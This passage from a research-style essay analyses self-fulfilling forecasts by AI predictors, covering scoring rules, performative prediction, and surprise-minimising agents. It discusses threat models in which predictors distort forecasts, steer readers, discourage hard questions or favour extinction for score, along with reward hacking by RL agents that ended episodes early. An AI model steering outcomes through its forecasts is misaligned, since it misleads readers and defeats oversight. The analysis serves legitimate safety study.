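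Chan also asked whether fines would help. In the model, an auditor is more likely to catch a forecaster whose announcement is further from the original probability, and a forecaster who is caught pays a penalty. Chan proves that, under any strictly proper rule and in both models, no finite penalty makes the original probability the best announcement, unless that probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. The expected fine for a very small lie is close to zero, for the same reason that the scoring penalty is. For the quadratic rule and the drift model, the best announcement is

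p + α(2p − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α),

where p is now the original probability, α is the drift and k measures the expected fine. With no fine, this gives the 80% found above. With k = 2 it gives 63.3%, and with k = 8 it gives 61%. So fines reduce the problem a good deal without removing it.

Chan finds one way to remove the incentive within the model, which is to pay the forecaster a fixed salary and rely on the audit alone. The scoring rule then has no effect, and the auditor must be able to recognise a forecast that differs from the original probability. Chan concedes that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. The audit also applies a different standard of honesty from the one used so far, because it rewards reporting the original probability. In the reversion model, a forecaster who announces the original 90% brings about a probability of 64%, so the audit would reward the forecaster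 for misinforming readers.

### Would a better scoring rule help?

The error formula suggests a remedy, which is to choose a curve G for which g(p)/g′(p) is small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues do this for two outcomes with a family of exponential rules that includes the earlier 2eᵖ, the case K = 1:

G(p) = (2/K)e^(Kp).

For these rules the ratio is exactly 1/K at every p, so the error is at most the slope of f divided by K. A designer who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can make the error as small as they want by raising K. In the first example, K = 8 lowers the best announcement from 80% to 68.3%, and the actual probability is then 63.3%. With K = 40, the best announcement is 61.7% and the actual probability is 60.7%.

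The difficulty is that the stakes become very uneven. With K = 40, the same small misreport lowers the expected score about 485 million times as much when the actual probability is 75% as when it is 25%. With K = 8, the ratio is about 55. A human expert would earn a great deal for precision at high probabilities and almost nothing at low ones, and an AI trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high.

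Theorem 6 shows that other rules cannot avoid this entirely. For a fixed limit on the slope of f, any rule that keeps the error below some ε must have stakes whose unevenness grows exponentially with 1/ε. However, the minimum unevenness the theorem requires is much smaller than that of the exponential rules. For a slope of 0.4 and an error of at most a tenth of a point, the theorem's formula implies that the penalty for one particular small misreport varies by a factor of at least 3.7 million between 25% and 75%. For an error of at most one point, the formula gives a factor below 1, so it rules out nothing. A designer who can tolerate an error of about a point might still find a more practical rule.

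With three or more outcomes, even impractically high stakes do not help. By Theorem 7, for any limit on the forecaster's influence, there is some error that no proper scoring rule can prevent. In the proof, G is a surface above the triangle of possible forecasts, and honest forecasts along the same contour line would all earn the same score. The forecaster can move its announcement sideways along a contour. The proof constructs a world where this movement shifts the true probabilities uphill, towards ones that earn more. The announcement is then wrong, but it earns more than any nearly accurate one. In a yes-or-no forecast, the forecaster can only move up or down a single line, so it has no sideways direction to exploit.

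When influence is weak, the error that the theorem proves unavoidable is small, about 0.013 times the slope of f. The quadratic rule guarantees only that the error stays below about 0.82 times the slope. The best possible rule for three outcomes would guarantee a limit somewhere between those figures, so the theorem doesn't rule out a large improvement on the quadratic rule.

Even a perfect remedy of this kind would make the forecasts accurate but leave the forecaster favouring some outcomes over others. In the bank example, an exponential rule would only replace a slightly false announcement of panic with an accurate announcement. Whether that announcement was of panic or calm would depend on how the designer had labelled the outcomes.

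Boeken and colleagues reach a related negative result for conditional forecasts, which describe what would happen under each of several actions. They imagine a forecaster that falsely predicts a terrible traffic jam on Route A, where jams are hard to predict, so that drivers take the more predictable Route B. The forecaster then gets a good score for Route B, and nobody tests its claim about Route A. Their theorem covers questions for which exactly one conditional forecast is correct. Even for these, any ordinary scoring rule that gives a higher score to a slightly wrong forecast of an easy outcome than to a correct forecast of a hard one will sometimes reward a false forecast about the action people actually take. The remaining options change what the designer rewards. For instance, the designer could score several competing predictors jointly, or estimate the gap between forecast and reality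 from repeated outcomes and penalise only that gap.

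## Are the most predictable outcomes bad for people?

Even if a designer eliminated every false forecast, a predictor could still steer people towards whichever correct forecast scores best. Hudson and Treutlein suspect that, because life is chaotic, the most predictable worlds are ones in which all humans are dead or controlled by a malign superintelligence. How much the steering matters depends on whether they are right.

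The most predictable outcomes may be bad for people, since a city with no living people has no elections, fashions or share prices to forecast. But scoring a predictor on accuracy leads to such an outcome only if four conditions hold. Human choices must be the main source of uncertainty in whatever the predictor forecasts. The simpler state must last long enough to make up for the accuracy lost during the upheaval that produces it. A forecast must be able to bring that state about. And a person or machine must remain to ask questions, check the answers and award points.

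### Do people make the world harder to predict?

People's choices matter a lot for many of the questions put to forecasters, which concern prices, elections, wars and new products. They matter much less for rain or earthquakes. Suppose a city's daily electricity demand has a variance of 100, with 64 coming from the weather and 36 from people's choices, and the two are independent. A forecaster who somehow fixed everyone's choices would cut the expected squared error from 100 to 64, and could cut it further only by controlling the weather.

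People also make things more predictable. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), a paper on AI agents that avoid surprise, points out that humans build cities and supply them with water, food, gas and electricity to shield themselves from surprises. The temperature in a heated office, for example, is easier to forecast than in the street. If everyone who maintained the heating died, the office temperature would become as hard to forecast as the street's.

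The superintelligence in the claim may also be harder to model than the humans it replaced. A novice watching a chess champion play a beginner can predict who will win but not the next move. Similarly, some questions about a world under a powerful controller might be easy to forecast and others nearly impossible.

Good outcomes can also be highly predictable. A town in which everyone is vaccinated against measles can expect almost no cases next year, and a symmetric scoring rule rewards near-certain safety as much as near-certain disaster. There may be far more ways to hold a variable fixed that are bad for people than good, in which case a predictor with no regard for human welfare would probably choose a bad one. This argument is strong if the predictor can choose freely among all physically possible worlds, but a predictor that only issues forecasts can reach only the worlds that its readers'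 reactions lead to.

Hudson and Treutlein have a more general reason for concern, which doesn't depend on chaos. Nobody has aligned any goals the predictor might have with human values, so Hudson and Treutlein would rather it didn't steer the world in any direction. This is a reason to be cautious about any influence, but it gives no reason to expect extinction in particular.

The upheaval on the way to a simpler world also lowers a predictor's score. Suppose that a predictor faces a series of yes-or-no questions on which it can honestly forecast 90%, for an expected quadratic score of 0.82 each. A collapse turns the next 100 questions into coin tosses, which score 0.50 each, and after that it can forecast every question at 99%, for a score of 0.98. The predictor loses 32 points during the collapse and gains 0.16 per question afterwards, so it breaks even only after about 200 further questions.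 A predictor whose questions all resolve during the collapse would only lose points.

### Which disasters survive a warning?

A forecast of disaster usually gives its readers a reason to prevent it. Levmore gives the example of a teacher who warns a student that they are likely to fail an important test, so the student studies harder and passes.

The same thing can happen on a larger scale. Suppose that a town has a 90% chance of flooding if nobody prepares, and that every ten points in the forecast prompt enough work on the flood defences to lower the actual probability by eight:

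f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p.

A forecast of 90% then leads to an actual probability of 18%, and a forecast of 18% leads to one of about 76%. The only self-fulfilling forecast is 50%. It also maximises the expected score under the quadratic rule, although that score is only 0.50, the lowest an honest forecast can get. A forecast of near-certain flooding would score much higher if it were correct, but it can't be, because people would act on it.

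If nobody can do anything about a danger, a forecast of it has no influence, so it can neither defeat itself nor help the predictor cause the disaster. As Levmore remarks, icebergs do not respond to a captain's warning. The disasters a forecast can cause are therefore mainly those in which each person's sensible reaction makes things worse for everyone. In two of Levmore's examples, businesses build fewer factories because a central bank predicts a recession, and consumers hoard goods and drive up prices because a trusted expert predicts inflation. Bank runs and forecast-driven falls in share prices work the same way, and arms races can too.

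Institutions can make even these disasters less likely. A depositor whose savings are insured has less reason to join a run, and Levmore suggests that the law might reward investors who leave their money in. Levmore thinks it is often hard to know whether a prediction is more likely to defeat or fulfil itself, and does not claim that most warnings defeat themselves.

Hudson and Treutlein similarly conjecture that self-fulfilling forecasts in general will tend to look good to the people who receive them, because people usually don't take an action if they learn it will turn out badly for them. AI safety researchers often worry that a system optimised to look good will do so at the expense of being good. That pressure is weaker here, because a forecast only has to look good enough for people to go along with it, and the predictor gains nothing by making it look better than that.

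This protection covers only the people who read the forecast, who may not be the people it harms, and only the harms that those readers can foresee. A forecast of a company's profit is a single number, with no warning about what the company will do to earn it. Armstrong gives an extreme example in which an AI predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. Read as positions in the alphabet, the digits spell SUPERINT, a hint that the owner should build a superintelligence. If the owner does so, the superintelligence delivers exactly that profit and then pursues any other goals it has. Armstrong adds that the AI need not be malicious, as it may give this number simply because the forecast would come true.

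The flood example also shows a more ordinary link between predictability and harm. If the townspeople stopped responding to warnings, floods would become almost twice as likely, with a probability of 90%, and the predictor's expected score would rise from 0.50 to 0.82. A permanent sea wall that lowered the risk to 10% whatever people did would raise the score just as much. But a single forecast could bring about either change only in time for later floods, so a predictor that considers only its present score has no incentive to cause either one.

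### Bad forecasts without a preference for predictability

Armstrong's example of the perverse donor shows that a self-fulfilling forecast can be very bad even if the predictor has no preference for predictable outcomes. In one version, the donor writes a cheque for £1,000,000 and then asks the recipient to predict the gift. After hearing the prediction, the donor tears up the cheque and writes a new one for £1 less than the prediction, with a minimum of £0. The only correct prediction is £0, and the recipient gets nothing. If the donor instead adds £1 to the prediction, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only correct prediction is £2,000,000.

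Neither the original cheque nor the size of the adjustment affects either result. A donor who subtracted a penny would also end up giving nothing.

Every outcome in this example is equally predictable, because the gift has no variance once the recipient has named an amount. Under squared error, every prediction above £0 is wrong by £1 and has a penalty of 1, while a prediction of £0 has no penalty. A predictor therefore loses the recipient a million pounds to improve its score by one point. Even a predictor that only corrects past errors, without foreseeing its own influence, would predict £1,000,000, then £999,999, then £999,998, and eventually £0.

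The example only works if the donor follows the prediction almost completely. Suppose the donor instead moves only part of the way from the original amount towards the prediction, then subtracts £1. If the donor moves 90% of the way, the only correct prediction is £999,990, which is £10 less than the original cheque. The donor would have to move 99.9999% of the way for the gift to disappear. This supports Armstrong's own view that self-fulfilling forecasts are usually not far from what would have happened anyway, except when they suggest a new course of action.

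One of his examples of that exception is a company with a yearly profit of $100,000. An AI predicts that next year's profit will be zero. The owner concludes that a serious problem is coming and gives up, and the company fails. If the AI had predicted $10 million, the owner might have looked for the one project that could earn that much, cancelled everything else and risked the company on it.

An accuracy score does distinguish between these two forecasts. If the project has a 10% chance of earning $100 million and otherwise earns nothing, the $10 million forecast is correct on average, but actual profit has a standard deviation of $30 million. A closed company reliably earns nothing, so a predictor penalised by squared error would favour closure. This is perhaps the best small-scale support for Hudson and Treutlein's claim. Ending an activity is often an easy way to make its results predictable,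 since people only have to give up.

### How much of the world is worth simplifying?

Researchers call a predictor myopic if it considers only the score of its current forecast. A myopic predictor asked for tomorrow's copper price gains by making that price easier to predict. It gains nothing by making the rest of the world more predictable, and a war or an epidemic would probably make copper harder to predict. It could still cause harm in order to make that one price predictable, for instance by starting a panic that closes the copper exchange.

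The incentive can be far larger for a non-myopic predictor, which also counts the scores of its later forecasts. Suppose it expects to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions with odds of 60 to 40, and one misleading answer now would shift the odds on all of them to 99 to 1. Under the quadratic rule, the expected score for an honest answer to each question would rise from 0.52 to 0.98, a total gain of about 460 points. The misleading answer would lose at most about 1.5 points, by scoring −1 instead of an expected 0.52.

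With those numbers, the predictor makes up for the sacrifice after four later questions. The sacrifice would be worth making even with only a 1 in 300 chance of working. If the predictor valued each later question 10% less than the one before, the later gains would still be worth about 4.1 points, well above the points it sacrificed.

Small effects add up when a predictor answers enough questions, though it is hard to imagine one answer that transforms a thousand questions. Moving the probability on a single question from 60% to 60.1% adds only 0.0004 points to the expected score, but the same shift on a million questions adds 400. A distorted forecast can also lose very few points. If the present forecast doesn't affect its own outcome, announcing 65% when the true probability is 60% lowers the expected score by just 0.005. A non-myopic predictor might therefore make many slight distortions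 that nobody would notice, instead of one dramatic false forecast.

Hudson and Treutlein point out that such a predictor can also try to influence which questions people ask. A predictor that maximises total accuracy does best with a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises total inaccuracy does best when nobody asks it anything. For a single forecast the two aims are equivalent, because adding a fixed amount to every score doesn't change which forecast is best. When the number of questions can change, the two aims favour different behaviour.

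| What the predictor is asked | Total quadratic score | The same, minus 1 per question | Total logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions at 60 to 40 | 520 | −480 | −673 |
| 1,000 questions at 99 to 1 | 980 | −20 | −56 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the predictor, the extinction of everyone who asks questions would be the worst of these results under the ordinary quadratic rule, unless machines carried on asking. It would be the best under the logarithmic rule, or under the quadratic rule with one point subtracted per question. Whether a non-myopic predictor has an incentive to keep people alive can therefore depend on an additive constant that designers have no reason to think about when they grade forecasts one at a time.

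A predictor can also raise its score much more easily by getting users to ask easier questions than by making the world simpler. It gains the same 460 points if its users lose interest in elections and start asking whether the sun will rise. It might achieve this by giving vague or discouraging answers to hard questions. That would make the predictor less useful and perhaps leave the public less well informed, which is a real harm, but very different from the one Hudson and Treutlein claim. Their claim fits better with another non-myopic goal they mention, in which a predictor aims to make its internal model match the world regardless of what anyone asks, so every unpredictable person is a source of error.

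Myopia limits the damage only if it is strict. Hudson and Treutlein discuss a predictor that is myopic except that it breaks ties between forecasts by choosing the one that makes later forecasts easier. They think training is unlikely to produce such a predictor, but in the bank example, this tie-breaking could determine whether there is calm or panic.

They also describe a myopic predictor that treats its own choice as evidence of what its copies, and its own past and future runs, choose. Suppose each of many copies can give up 0.1 points on its own question to make the others' questions easier, and if all of them do so, each gains 0.3 points from the others' help. A copy that expects the others to reason as it does comes out 0.2 points ahead by taking part, even though it cares only about its own present score. This argument doesn't depend on whether training produces non-myopic predictors.

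### The dark-room problem

Cognitive scientists have debated a claim similar to the one about predictable worlds. According to predictive processing, a family of theories about the brain, the mind's core aim is to minimise errors in its predictions about what it will experience. Critics object that the best way to do that would be to sit in a dark, silent room where nothing happens. Most people would hate this, so the theory is either wrong or incomplete.

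*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist answers that surprise is always relative to a model. The signals in a dark room vary little, but an animal whose evolved model leads it to expect food and light will find their absence surprising. Only an animal adapted to caves would find the room unsurprising, and such animals exist.

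Average surprise is the expected logarithmic score with its sign reversed. Suppose an animal expects to be well fed 95% of the time. If it goes out to look for food and this expectation is correct, its average surprise is 0.20. In an empty dark room, where it is never fed, its average surprise is 3.0, so it should leave. But if it can change its expectation to never being fed, its surprise in the room falls to zero, and it should stay.

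A predictor scored on accuracy is much more like the animal that can change its expectations. Designers want it to forecast whatever will happen, so it has no fixed expectation that people will be alive and well. The physicist's answer explains how an animal might avoid the dark room, but it gives no reason to think an accuracy score would protect people.

Friston and colleagues also have the information theorist object that the answer may be circular. If the model can contain any expectations at all, minimising surprise is compatible with almost any behaviour. Sun and Firestone pressed this objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They argued that hunger alone wouldn't drive a surprise-minimiser out of the room, because growing hunger is easy to predict. If people leave dark rooms because they predict they won't stay, then one could also say that people give to charity or dance because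 they predict they will.

Two groups replied. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argued that brains have built-in optimistic predictions, such as that blood sugar will be adequate, and that people act to make these predictions true. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argued that an agent that minimises error over the long term will explore, because what it learns now lets it predict better later.

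Sun and Firestone responded to the argument from optimism in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. They imagined a room with an intravenous drip and a thermostat that met every bodily need, and doubted that anyone would stay there either. They also argued that optimism reintroduces desires under another name, since an optimistic prediction is roughly a prediction that one will get what one wants. The same difficulty arises for AI. Hudson and Treutlein note that a predictor could choose the self-fulfilling forecast that is best for humanity, but only if its designers had first given it the right values, a problem they had hoped to avoid by building a mere predictor.

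The argument from curiosity is also only partly reassuring. A non-myopic predictor might have an incentive to keep people running experiments and collecting data while it could still learn from them, but that incentive would disappear once it could predict well enough.

Sun and Firestone's other main objection, which is more encouraging, is that people often try to prove their own gloomy predictions wrong. Someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight may bring less cash or ask friends to keep an eye on them. If people simply acted to make their predictions come true, the prediction would lead them to drink more. People who read forecasts of disaster may react in the same way, which is further reason to think that many of those forecasts would defeat themselves.

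The dark-room debate is about whether minimising error can explain human and animal behaviour, so neither side offers evidence about trained predictors. Unlike an animal, which constantly senses its surroundings and can enter or leave a room, a predictor is graded on particular questions and changes the world only through those who read its predictions. For a myopic predictor, the equivalent of a dark room is a single question whose answer is certain.

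### What did surprise-minimising agents do?

Berseth and colleagues built AI agents that were rewarded only for low surprise. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the arrangement of blocks in Tetris. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability that a simple statistical model assigns to that state. The program then refits the model to all the states seen so far in the episode, so familiar states earn more. The agent also receives the model's current parameters as input, which lets it learn how its actions affect later surprise. Standard reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to more reward, trains the agent to maximise its total reward over the episode.

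The experimenters chose environments in which things go wrong if the agent does nothing. In Tetris, played on a small 4-by-10 board, blocks pile up. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, enemies throw fireballs. In other environments, a simulated humanoid robot slides towards a cliff, or stands on a pedestal while objects fly at it.

Agents rewarded for low surprise mostly learned useful behaviour in these experiments. After 3,000 rounds of training, the Tetris agent played almost perfectly without losing a game, and did as well as an agent rewarded for survival. The Doom agents learned to dodge fireballs, and the robot learned to brace itself at the edge of the cliff. Agents rewarded for novelty did worse, and some made the robot jump off the cliff.

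The paper also reports the estimated entropy of the states each kind of agent visited. Lower entropy means the states were more predictable, and entropy can be negative when states are continuous.

| Game | Random play | Novelty-seeking agent | Surprise-minimising agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| Doom, "Take Cover" | −5.9 | −4.7 | −13.2 |
| Doom, "Defend the Line" | 19.9 | 19.6 | −23.4 |
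| River Raid | 269.1 | 264.4 | 274.9 |

In River Raid, an Atari game, the surprise-minimising agent ended up with slightly more entropy than random play. The experimenters expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games, which don't become chaotic by themselves.

An appendix describes less reassuring behaviour. In early versions of the Doom experiments, the agents learned to end each episode as soon as possible, because a new episode returned them to a familiar starting position. The experimenters had to switch on "god mode", a setting that prevents the player from dying. In Tetris, agents could keep entropy low by quickly stacking all the pieces in one tower and losing. The experimenters changed the program so that losing cleared the board without ending the episode or resetting the statistical model, and the agent then had to learn to clear rows.

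So the same reward could lead an agent to die early or to play expertly, depending on what happened after it lost. A non-myopic predictor under the logarithmic rule resembles the early Doom agents, because its total score is highest when the questions stop.

The robot experiments suggest that early endings don't explain all the results. When the experimenters retrained the robot with episodes of fixed length, it still learned to avoid falling in the cliff and pedestal tasks, although it had trouble learning a harder task with a treadmill.

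Another environment is relevant to whether a predictor would accept upheaval to get calm later. In a maze called "Haunted House", enemies chase the agent, which can escape to a safe room through doors that move between episodes. Searching for the doors is more surprising than staying put. With an added bonus for exploration, the agent learned to search, accepting more surprise early in the episode in return for much less later. Without the bonus, it didn't explore enough to find the room.

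The agent was also protecting the player or robot it controlled. Its observations came from the player's screen or the robot's body, so a fireball or a fall was a surprise to be avoided. Enemies made those observations less predictable, and Berseth and colleagues report that agents learned to shoot them. In the Atari game Carnival, the agent reduced the number of moving objects. Humans in Hudson and Treutlein's scenario are in the position of the enemies and moving objects, so the agents' skill at keeping the player alive is little evidence that humans would be safe. Berseth and colleagues stress that behaviour depends strongly on what the agent observes, much as a predictor's incentives depend on which questions people ask it.

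These agents differ from a predictor in how they act and how they learn. They move, shoot or place blocks at every step, while a predictor can only publish a forecast and wait for people to react. Reinforcement learning rewarded them for the later effects of their actions, so they were non-myopic by design within each episode.

The experiment most similar to publishing a forecast involved energy prices. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) describes a simulated controller that influences energy use through prices. The experimenters added the low-surprise reward, with a weight of about 0.12, to the controller's usual energy reward. Energy use became steadier than under the same controller without the addition, which is useful for a power grid. The controller made behaviour more predictable just by announcing prices, but its training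 explicitly rewarded it for the effects of those prices.

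## Does ordinary gradient training teach a predictor to prefer predictable outcomes?

Unlike the surprise-minimising agents, most forecasting models don't learn by reinforcement. Developers compare the model's forecast with what happened and use gradient descent to nudge each parameter in the direction that would have improved the score. The main reply to the fourth step of the argument is that these nudges don't reward a forecast for changing the outcome.

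### Training on settled outcomes

Suppose a developer trains a model on records of 10,000 banks, each with the information available at the time and whether a run followed. The model's predictions can't change these records. If it gives a 90% chance of a run to a bank that had no run in 1994, it loses points, even if publishing that forecast in 1994 would have caused one. The response function f is flat, so the model can't improve its score by steering outcomes.

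Treutlein and Hudson, who raised the worry about underspecification, also offer a reply to it. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, they suggest that a model trained on historical data may learn a good picture of the world, and learn to match its forecasts to that picture, without learning to influence outcomes.

Such a model must still choose what to announce once people start reading its forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson describe its reasoning as a game between two parts of the model. One part chooses a forecast p to match the model's beliefs, q. The other revises q to fit a world in which the model has announced p. The game can settle only where p = q = f(p), which means the forecast is self-fulfilling. For the bank, 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling, and the game doesn't favour the more predictable ones.

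This result requires each part to take the other's choice as given. If the forecasting part anticipated how the beliefs would respond to its announcement, it would pick the score-maximising forecast. Training on historical data neither rewards nor penalises such anticipation, so Hudson and Treutlein still worried about underspecification.

### What a gradient update leaves out

The answer is less obvious for live data. The developer publishes a forecast, waits for the outcome and trains the model on it, so the forecast may have influenced the outcome it is scored against.

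The difference between ordinary training and score-maximisation follows from the formula for the expected score, S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p). If q stays fixed while p changes, the score changes at the rate

g(p) + g′(p)(q − p) − g(p) = g′(p)(q − p).

If q depends on the forecast, so that q = f(p), there is another effect to add. Each unit of q changes the score by g(p), and each unit of p changes q by f′(p). Adding the two effects gives the rate of change used earlier to show that score-maximising forecasts are usually inaccurate:

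g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

With three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues write the same result as

Dg(p)ᵀ(f(p) − p) + Df(p)ᵀg(p),

where D stands for a table of slopes and ᵀ means swapping its rows and columns.

The part containing f(p) − p is a correction term. It pulls the forecast towards the actual probability and vanishes when the two are equal. The part containing g(p) is an influence term, which rewards the forecaster for moving the outcome towards probabilities that earn more. For the bank run under the quadratic rule, the two terms have these values, where a positive number means that raising the forecast would improve the score:

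| Announced probability of a run | Correction term | Influence term |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −0.64 |
| 55% | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| 60% | 0 | +0.49 |
| 70% | +0.07 | +0.90 |
| 90% | 0 | +1.02 |

At all three self-fulfilling forecasts, the correction term is zero and the influence term pushes towards certainty. At 55%, the correction term alone would lower the forecast, but the influence term is stronger, so a predictor that followed both would keep raising its forecast until it reached 100%.

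Ordinary training on live outcomes supplies only the correction term. Suppose the newspaper's AI announces 70% and the developer uses a step size of 0.01. If a run follows, the update raises the forecast by 1.2 percentage points, and if no run follows, it lowers the forecast by 2.8 points. Announcing 70% makes the actual probability 71.8%, so on average the update raises the forecast by 0.07 points, towards 71.8%. The announcement affects how often each update occurs, but each update is calculated with the observed outcome held fixed, so it includes no credit for making that outcome more likely.

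Ordinary training calculates the slope of the score for each outcome that occurs, and these slopes average out over many outcomes. This leaves out the forecast's effect on the probabilities of those outcomes. To maximise the score, a developer would have to include that effect by first averaging the score, using probabilities that shift with the forecast, and then calculating the slope of that average.

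Machine learning software has a command, called stop-gradient or detach, that holds a quantity constant when calculating slopes. Live training treats the outcome as constant even without this command, because the outcome enters the program as recorded data, with no formula linking it to the forecast.

This calculation resolves much of a disagreement in the comments on Maxwell's 2019 post about the Predict-O-Matic. Lukas Finnveden argued that if developers grade a model on what happens after it makes a forecast, training will favour models that account for their own influence and find self-fulfilling forecasts. Maxwell replied that gradient descent doesn't simulate the future to discover this feedback. Finnveden agreed that gradient descent treats the data as constant, and was more confident that his argument applied to an algorithm that makes random changes until something works. Finnveden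 was right that live training leads towards self-fulfilling forecasts, because the correction term vanishes only at such forecasts. But it vanishes at a self-fulfilling forecast of 60% just as it does at one of 90%, so this training doesn't favour either. This conclusion doesn't carry over to methods that try out forecasts and keep whichever scored well, as reinforcement learning does.

### When does retraining settle down?

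Developers often retrain a model on what has happened since the last version. *Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, gives the standard analysis. In what they call repeated risk minimisation, the developer publishes a model, collects the outcomes that follow, fits the best model to those outcomes and repeats the process with the new model. A model is "performatively stable" if this procedure returns the same model. For a single probability graded by a strictly proper rule, the best fit is the actual probability under the previous forecast, so each new forecast is f of the old one, and the stable forecasts are exactly the self-fulfilling ones.

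Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, under three conditions:

- The loss, which is the score with its sign reversed, curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least γ, so that each round has one clear best model.
- The slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model's parameters or in the data.
- Changing the parameters by one unit shifts the distribution of the data by at most ε, and ε is smaller than γ/β.

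Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. For a single probability under the quadratic rule, εβ/γ < 1 is the earlier condition that the slope of f stays between −1 and 1. If the slope is 0.4, six rounds remove more than 99% of the initial error. If it is 0.99, removing that much takes 459 rounds.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is not met. In the earlier example of f(p) = 1 − p, retraining overreacts, so a forecast of 90% is followed by 10%, 90%, 10% and so on for ever. Smaller steps solve this, since a developer who moves the forecast only halfway towards the latest outcome frequency reaches 50% at once. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that reusing data from earlier rounds also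 makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems. In the example above, fitting the forecast to the two latest rounds together gives 50%.

Real training uses individual outcomes, not exact probabilities. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to this case. It compares publishing a new model after every outcome with making several updates between publications, and proves that both reach the stable model if the model's influence on outcomes is weak enough. In the paper's experiments, publishing after every outcome generally worked better when influence was weak, and making several updates first worked better when it was strong.

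Their running example is a forecast of travel time on a road that drivers avoid when they expect delays. Suppose the trip usually takes 30 minutes, rain would add 10, and each minute the forecast rises above 30 keeps enough drivers away to shorten the trip by half a minute. A forecast of 40 minutes on a rainy day then produces a trip of 35. Retraining on that gives a forecast of 35 and a trip of 37.5, and the process settles at about 36.7 minutes. This forecast also maximises the score. The forecast changes the average travel time but not how widely times scatter around it, so the predictor gains nothing by steering the outcome.

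In other cases, retraining ends at the worst forecast available. Suppose that people follow a forecast most of the way, with

f(p) = 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5).

Announcing 100% makes the actual probability 90% and earns an expected quadratic score of 0.80. Retraining then lowers the forecast to 90%, 82% and 75.6%, on the way to 50%, while the score falls to 0.69, 0.62 and eventually 0.50, the lowest possible score in this example. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves more generally that even when retraining is guaranteed to converge to the only stable model, that model can have the highest loss of any model once its influence on outcomes is counted. A training method that rewarded steering outcomes would move away from such a model.

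The same contrast appears in the theory of regret, which compares a forecaster's total score with what some alternative would have scored. Suppose the newspaper always announces a 10% chance of a run and scores 0.82 on average. Always announcing 100% would score −0.80 on the outcomes that occurred, so the newspaper has no regret by that measure. But it does have regret if the alternative is scored on the outcomes it would have caused, because announcing 100% would have started a panic and scored 0.892. Oesterheld and colleagues use the version with fixed outcomes and prove that, under mild conditions, a forecaster's average regret shrinks to zero if and only if its average prediction error does. The forecaster may even keep switching between self-fulfilling forecasts without building up regret.

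These theorems describe simpler systems than a modern AI model. The loss of a large neural network does not curve upwards everywhere in its parameters, so the convergence proof of Perdomo and colleagues does not directly apply. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the framework by making the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. Unlike the convergence proof, the absence of the influence term does not depend on the shape of the loss, because it follows from treating the observed outcome as fixed.

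### Which forecast does the bank end up with?

A theorem that guarantees a single stable model cannot apply to a bank with three self-fulfilling forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a local version, in which gradient training that starts close enough to a self-fulfilling forecast converges to it if influence is weak enough at that point. Under the quadratic rule, this again requires a slope with absolute value below 1.

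The slopes of the bank's response function explain why the self-correcting newspaper ended at 10% or 90%. They are 0.4 at 10%, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. Close to 10%, each round of retraining therefore removes about 60% of the remaining error, and close to 90% it removes about 36%. Close to 60%, each round makes the error 22.5% larger. Two newspapers that start only two points apart, on either side of 60%, end up far from each other:

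| Rounds of retraining | Starting at 59% | Starting at 61% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 62.7% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 67.0% |
| 15 | 36.7% | 75.9% |
| 20 | 13.5% | 85.8% |

Both newspapers end at a more predictable outcome than the one they started near. The slopes explain this without any preference for predictability, because the least predictable of the three forecasts happens to be unstable in this example. In the example where retraining fell from 100% to 50%, the least predictable forecast was stable, and training moved towards it. The score also doesn't determine whether training ends at 10% or 90%. Adding a bonus to the score whenever no run occurs, for instance, would change the score-maximising forecast but none of the numbers in the table.

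The starting point of retraining affects where it ends only if there is more than one equilibrium it could reach. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows that the effect of the starting point fades at a geometric rate when the best new forecast is a linear function of the old one plus a constant and influence is weak. *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2021) studies problems with several equilibria, maps which starting points lead to each one, and says that many real situations probably have several equilibria too.

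A predictor first trained on historical data starts with forecasts close to the frequencies in its records. If similar banks suffered runs 5% of the time, the newspaper's first forecast will be near 5%, and retraining will raise it to 10%. If the developer used records from a banking crisis in which 70% of similar banks suffered runs, the first forecast will be near 70%, and retraining will raise it to 90%. The predictor's forecasts will then be very accurate and help keep the panic going, even though it has no incentive to do so.

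Chance also matters near the dividing line. If the predictor updates after each outcome with a step size of 0.01, a run in the first round raises its forecast from 59% to 60.6%, and from there the average update leads to panic.

So the reply removes the reason to expect a predictor to steer toward disaster, but it does not show that training will avoid one. Oesterheld and colleagues say only that a predictor trained this way could be safer, because its forecasts are honest and it does not choose among them to serve a goal. Treutlein and Hudson would still prefer predictors that forecast only things they cannot influence. They also warn that, on new questions, a trained model may pursue a different objective from the one training rewarded. Calculations about gradients cannot rule this out.

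### Self-fulfilling forecasts without self-awareness

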